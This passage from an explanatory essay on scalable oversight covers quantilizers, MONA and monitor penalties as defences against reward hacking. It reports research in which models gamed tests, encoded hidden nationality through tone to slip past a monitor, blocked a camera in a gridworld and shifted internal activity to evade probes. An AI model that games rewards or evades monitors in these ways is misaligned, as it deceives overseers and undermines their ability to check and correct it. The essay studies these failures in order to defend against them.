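In a separate experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone got 75 per cent right and people who could chat with it got 69 per cent. Those who also read the model's arguments for both answers got 73 per cent, not significantly different from the model alone. The researchers stress that they tested only simple arrangements with non-experts, and that longer debates or expert judges might do better.

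These studies support the general worry that people's prior trust in a helper can distort their judgement without any deception. They provide much less evidence about self-protection, because the raters were judging a model's answers and had none of their own to defend. The raters also worked alone or voted without discussion, so no message could spread between them.

### Testing the arguments in a real tree

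Researchers could test most of this without training a model. They could arrange people in trees of 21, with one person at the top, four who report to that person, and four who report to each of those. Twenty trees would need 420 participants, about as many as Shi and colleagues had. The questions would be about a long document that only the people at the bottom can read, and the experimenters would know the right answers.

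To test selection, the experimenters could plant true and false statements at the bottom, after asking outside readers how compelling each one sounds, and then count how many of each kind reach the top. If compelling falsehoods reach the top more often than less compelling truths, and the gap widens when the trees have a fourth level, that would support Wentworth's argument. In half the trees, people at every level could look up a few statements in the document, which would show how much checking the facts slows the process.

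To test for self-protection, the experimenters could show people evidence against an answer they have already sent up the tree and let them revise it. Other people would see the same evidence and revise a stranger's answer. If people leave out the evidence more often when the answer is their own, even with no money or reputation at stake, they have a reflex to protect their own answers. If they do it only when a bonus depends on having their answers accepted, Dai was right to blame incentives.

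Dai's claim about values is harder to test because there are no agreed answers to check against. But the experimenters could have a tree decide a moral question in fragments, then show the participants the whole question and the verdict their fragments produced. If the participants reject verdicts on unfamiliar questions much more often than on familiar ones, either their judgement or the way the tree combined it has failed outside the usual range. A model trained to imitate the participants, as H′ imitates H, could then replace them in a new set of trees. Comparing the two sets would show whether the omissions get rarer, stay the same or get worse once a model has learned them.

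## What changes to training make exploiting the evaluator less likely?

Developers may have to train models long before anyone knows how to make the people in the system more reliable. Meanwhile, they can change the training so that an evaluator's weaknesses do less damage. They can limit how strongly they optimise for high scores, stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps, penalise exploits that a monitor detects, or check some answers against something better than the usual evaluator.

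### Picking at random from the best answers

A drift penalty limits how far a model moves from its starting point on average, but the model can concentrate all of that movement on one kind of answer. A quantilizer limits each answer separately. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers for goals that leave out much of what people care about. MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that tries to make as much money as it can on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

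A quantilizer starts with ordinary answers from a source that people broadly trust, such as a model that imitates careful people. It ranks these answers by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. If q is 100 per cent, it just imitates the source. As q shrinks, it gets closer to always picking the highest-scoring answer.

Picking from the top 10 per cent discards the other 90 per cent, so the share of each remaining answer grows tenfold:

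new share ≤ old share ÷ q

No answer can become more than ten times as likely, however highly the evaluator scores it. An exploit that came up once in a thousand answers can therefore come up at most once in a hundred. The table applies this limit to the earlier example of a drift penalty, where right answers scored 0.8, ordinary wrong ones 0.3 and exploits 1.0.

| Picks from | Right answers | Wrong answers | Exploits | Average score |
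|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| Top 50% | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.80 |
| Top 1% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.82 |
| Top 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

In this example, keeping the top half of answers removes all the ordinary wrong ones, and selecting more strictly only raises the share of exploits. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent drifts by at most log 10, or about 2.3. A model limited only by the same average drift could raise the exploit's share from 0.1 per cent to about 43 per cent.

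The bound also covers harm that the score doesn't measure. If ordinary answers cause k units of such harm on average, the quantilizer's answers average at most k/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer offers the best guarantee when the score tends to overestimate quality. If the score tends to underestimate quality, either plain imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitation offers any guarantee.

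Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores, which were getting a car up a hill, making a robot hop, and playing pinball. Systems that fully optimised the score gamed it every time. In pinball, the system trapped the ball so that it bounced between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than these systems on all three tasks, but their advantage over plain imitation was much less clear. Imitating only the top 1 per cent of demonstrations helped a lot with the hopping robot, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than a system that imitated everything. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The best tenth of its 380 recorded games is only 38, which may be too few to learn from.

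### The cost of a limited search

In a comment on Saunders's 2019 post, Dai suggested quantilizing, which means picking at random from a model's top-scoring answers instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. He later pointed out that designers have to limit the search in advance for every case, which reduces performance wherever a wider search would have been safe. The limit holds back excellent answers as much as exploits. If a model comes up with a brilliant transit design once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent will produce it at most once in 100,000.

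The online post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues, more pessimistically, that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it needs a lot of computation to gain a small advantage. This seems too harsh when most ordinary answers are good and exploits are rare, as in the table, but it is a fair warning about tasks where good answers are as rare as exploits.

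A quantilizer is also only as safe as the ordinary answers it selects from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe, but raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. In amplification, the first set of answers could come from a model that imitates people. Picking from the top 10 per cent can make an exploit up to ten times more likely, so if each later round selects from the previous round's model, three rounds can make it up to a thousand times more likely. Developers could instead limit every round relative to the original imitator, but the tasks eventually become too hard for people, and then the imitator may have no good answers to select from.

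### Scoring each step by foresight

Some exploits take several steps. Suppose X drafts the checklist that H will use to score transit reports, and then writes a report. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that come after it, so it rewards X for drafting an easy checklist that lets the report score well. H may find nothing wrong with the checklist, because every item on it is reasonable.

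Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods reward a step differently:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the step's own reward plus all later rewards.
- MONA: the step's own reward plus the overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what it leads to.

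The reward for an easy checklist then depends only on how good a checklist H thinks it is. The model can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

The Google DeepMind researchers compared the two methods on three tasks. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and it was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on thorough tests the researchers kept out of training. The setting was quite artificial, because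 the researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers to leave room for improvement.

In the loan task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, but the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

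The model trained in the ordinary way exceeded this limit, even though a monitor that searched its summaries for nationality found almost nothing. The model had learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions became much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The model trained with MONA scored close to 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

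The last task used a small simulated grid. An agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the first box in the hole. Agents that optimised far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. In another test, training with MONA stopped an agent from using this trick after it had always done so.

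### What MONA leaves open

MONA does not stop a model from fooling the overseer with a single answer. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected result. The invented passenger forecast is also a single-step exploit, because the model writes one report and H gives it one score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later rewards, but the model still has an incentive to win approval for the current step, including by misleading the overseer. They recommend steps small enough to evaluate accurately, since exploits within one step are often easier to catch.

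The approval also has to be independent of real outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen model made the decision, and the result was used as the approval for each summary. Hacking returned because the model being trained learned to sway the frozen model through the tone of its summaries.

This conflicts with the online shop example, where training on ratings collected after customers learned more about their purchase produced a much better assistant. Later ratings help against flattery, which needs only one step. But they also reward multi-step schemes that make the outcome look good, so a developer has to judge which danger is greater.

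An amplified overseer could give better approval than a person alone, because H could ask copies of X where a step is likely to lead. Farquhar and colleagues warn that relying on such powerful predictors is risky. If the overseer in the loan task used a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Copies of X could mislead H in the same way if H asked whether a step would score well instead of whether it was a good idea.

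MONA also limits performance, because an overseer may not recognize a good action in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer judging it beforehand would probably have given it a low score. MONA can still improve on imitation. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each step, the trained model does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would start with better monitoring instead.

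### Penalising what a monitor catches

The monitor in the loan task made little difference. The researchers once reversed its reward by accident, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid nationality in the tone. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested monitors more thoroughly in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems, where it could cheat by replacing the function that tested its program. The monitor was either a probe of the model's internal activity or a larger language model that read its answers. The model lost points when the monitor flagged an answer.

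The researchers could detect this kind of cheating without the monitor, so they could tell whether it had declined or the monitor had just stopped noticing it. With simple penalties, most runs still ended in hacking, and the monitors became less accurate as the model learned to make its hacks look innocent. With a monitor, 29 per cent of hacks included explanations after the code and 21 per cent included printed test results with labels, compared with 5 per cent for each without one.

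When trained with the probe, the model first used hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Its internal activity did not change in ways that misled the probe further until hacking had become common. This is a bad sign for informed oversight, because penalizing a model based on what inspectors see inside it can teach it to look different inside.

Monitors whose errors were random worked better. Wong and colleagues simulated these by flipping some of the true labels at random. At 70 or 90 per cent accuracy, these simulated monitors matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. One would expect this if hacking depends on systematic errors.

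With these rewards, even an imperfect monitor can make cheating earn less on average than honest work. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. With a monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, a hack earned 3.5 points when missed and 0.5 when caught, so it averaged 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeded 35 per cent of the time averaged 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 points, minus 0.3 for false alarms, or 1.25. At these rates, honest work earns more as long as the model can solve more than 20 per cent of the problems. But if the model finds a kind of hack that the monitor always misses, that hack earns 3.5 points every time, which is more than honest attempts can average.

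Small penalties didn't stop the hacking, and increasing them caused other problems. In the harshest version, which doubled the penalty and scaled it to how strongly the probe or judge flagged an answer, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40 per cent of runs. Screening drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. The model then no longer learned to disguise its internal activity, but it still found hacks that the probe missed. Screening brought no benefit when a language model was the monitor.

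The team had more success in two other settings after it made the monitors more sensitive, added easier problems, and either used a stronger judge or screened with the probe. In one setting, the model gave medical advice and could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, it wrote biographies and could raise its score by inventing details. The table shows the change in hacking rate relative to training without a monitor.

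| Task and monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical advice, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

Monitors can reduce hacking and not just hide it, but their accuracy before training is a poor predictor of whether they will. On the programming task, four judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones held up better when the model trained against them. Judges that the model had never trained against also became less accurate on its answers, so a developer can't rely on a second judge to catch what the first one misses.

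A low hacking rate can also be misleading. The researchers trained one probe on hacks from three earlier runs, and it also suppressed hacking in new runs. But the model's internal activity still shifted to evade it, about as much as with the original probe. These results come from one small model, which did no written reasoning and trained on tasks with known loopholes. A larger model might evade monitors better.

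### Known answers and random audits

Adding easier problems can reduce hacking even without a monitor. With the original set of programming problems, all of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs ended in hacking. With an easier set, 60 per cent did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending these runs from 400 to 800 steps made only a small difference. The easier problems probably helped because the model earned rewards for honest work more often, so it had less to gain from cheating.

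The easier problems had the same loophole as the hard ones, though, so this wasn't quite anchoring. Anchoring means including some tasks with known answers, where exploiting the usual evaluator earns no reward. For a model that forecasts passenger numbers, developers could include transit lines that have already opened and hide the real figures from the model.

Random audits work in much the same way. A developer picks some answers after the model has written them and has a more expensive evaluator score them. Suppose an exploit usually earns 1.0 and an honest answer 0.8, while an exploit that fails an audit loses L points. If the audits catch every exploit they examine, exploiting stops paying when the share of audited answers exceeds

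0.2 ÷ (1 + L)

Random audits can remove the advantage of exploiting the evaluator. Suppose an undetected exploit scores 1 and an honest answer scores 0.8. If a caught exploit scores zero, trainers must audit 20 per cent of answers to make exploiting no better than answering honestly. If a caught exploit scores −3, auditing 5 per cent is enough. Audits that catch only half the exploits would have to be twice as common. If an audit costs 50 times as much as an ordinary check, auditing 5 per cent of answers on top of the ordinary checks makes evaluation 3.5 times as expensive.

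The same calculation applies to anchor tasks, as long as the model can't tell them from other tasks. If it can, it may learn to be honest only on anchor tasks. Auditing a random sample of answers after the model has given them is safer in this respect. But the expensive evaluator may have systematic errors too, and then training will favour exploits that get past both evaluators.

Some evidence suggests that honesty learned under a better evaluator may not last. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems using an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. In one run, the pass rate on these tests rose to 86 per cent, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent and then fell to 12 per cent. In one example, the model wrote that its program didn't sort the list as the task required,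 but that the tests would accept it.

When Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward based on the complete tests, visible hacking declined. But the models could still explain how to exploit the flawed tests when asked, and hacking quickly returned when the researchers restored the flawed reward. The experiment changed the reward for a whole stage of training instead of mixing in better checks throughout, so it isn't a direct test of anchoring. Still, it suggests that developers should keep the checks in place, because models may still know how to cheat after a period of honest training. No published experiment seems to have varied the rate of random audits and measured how much hacking declined.

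### Which remedies suit a divided task?

In a decomposed system, the copies that answer subquestions need rewards too. If those rewards depend on the final verdict, a copy can gain by influencing how others use its reply. The copy that estimates construction costs might learn to sound confident because that leads the copy that combines the replies to write a more persuasive report. The loan task shows that a model can learn this kind of influence even when the other model is frozen and can't cooperate.

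MONA's principle therefore suits a decomposed system well. Each reply is scored on how useful it looks to the overseer, not on what the rest of the team does with it. OpenAI's book project did something similar by not passing rewards between levels of summaries. But the copies get no reward for making their replies fit together, so the cost estimate can still assume fewer trains than the passenger forecast.

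Quantilizing each reply separately protects a report less well than quantilizing over complete reports. Suppose a report depends on 100 replies, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of being an exploit. About 1 per cent of reports will contain at least one. If the system picks every reply from the top 10 per cent, that share can rise to about 9.5 per cent. An exploit that needs four unlikely replies could become 10,000 times as likely. Developers could pick among complete reports instead, but they would have to produce several for every one they use.

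Monitors can miss an exploit because a reply that is part of it may look harmless on its own. More capable judges were harder to exploit in training, but amplification is meant for cases where no model stronger than X is available. A team of copies of X might monitor better than one copy, but if every copy misses the same hacks, X can learn to use those hacks.

Dividing a question helps with audits because many subquestions have answers that someone can check easily, such as whether a column of costs adds up. Developers can use these as anchors. But a report can still be wrong even if every reply passes its audit, so some audits have to redo the whole question. For a transit line, developers might pay independent engineers to make their own forecast without seeing X's. Such audits would be expensive, but they could catch contradictions like the one over how often the trains run.
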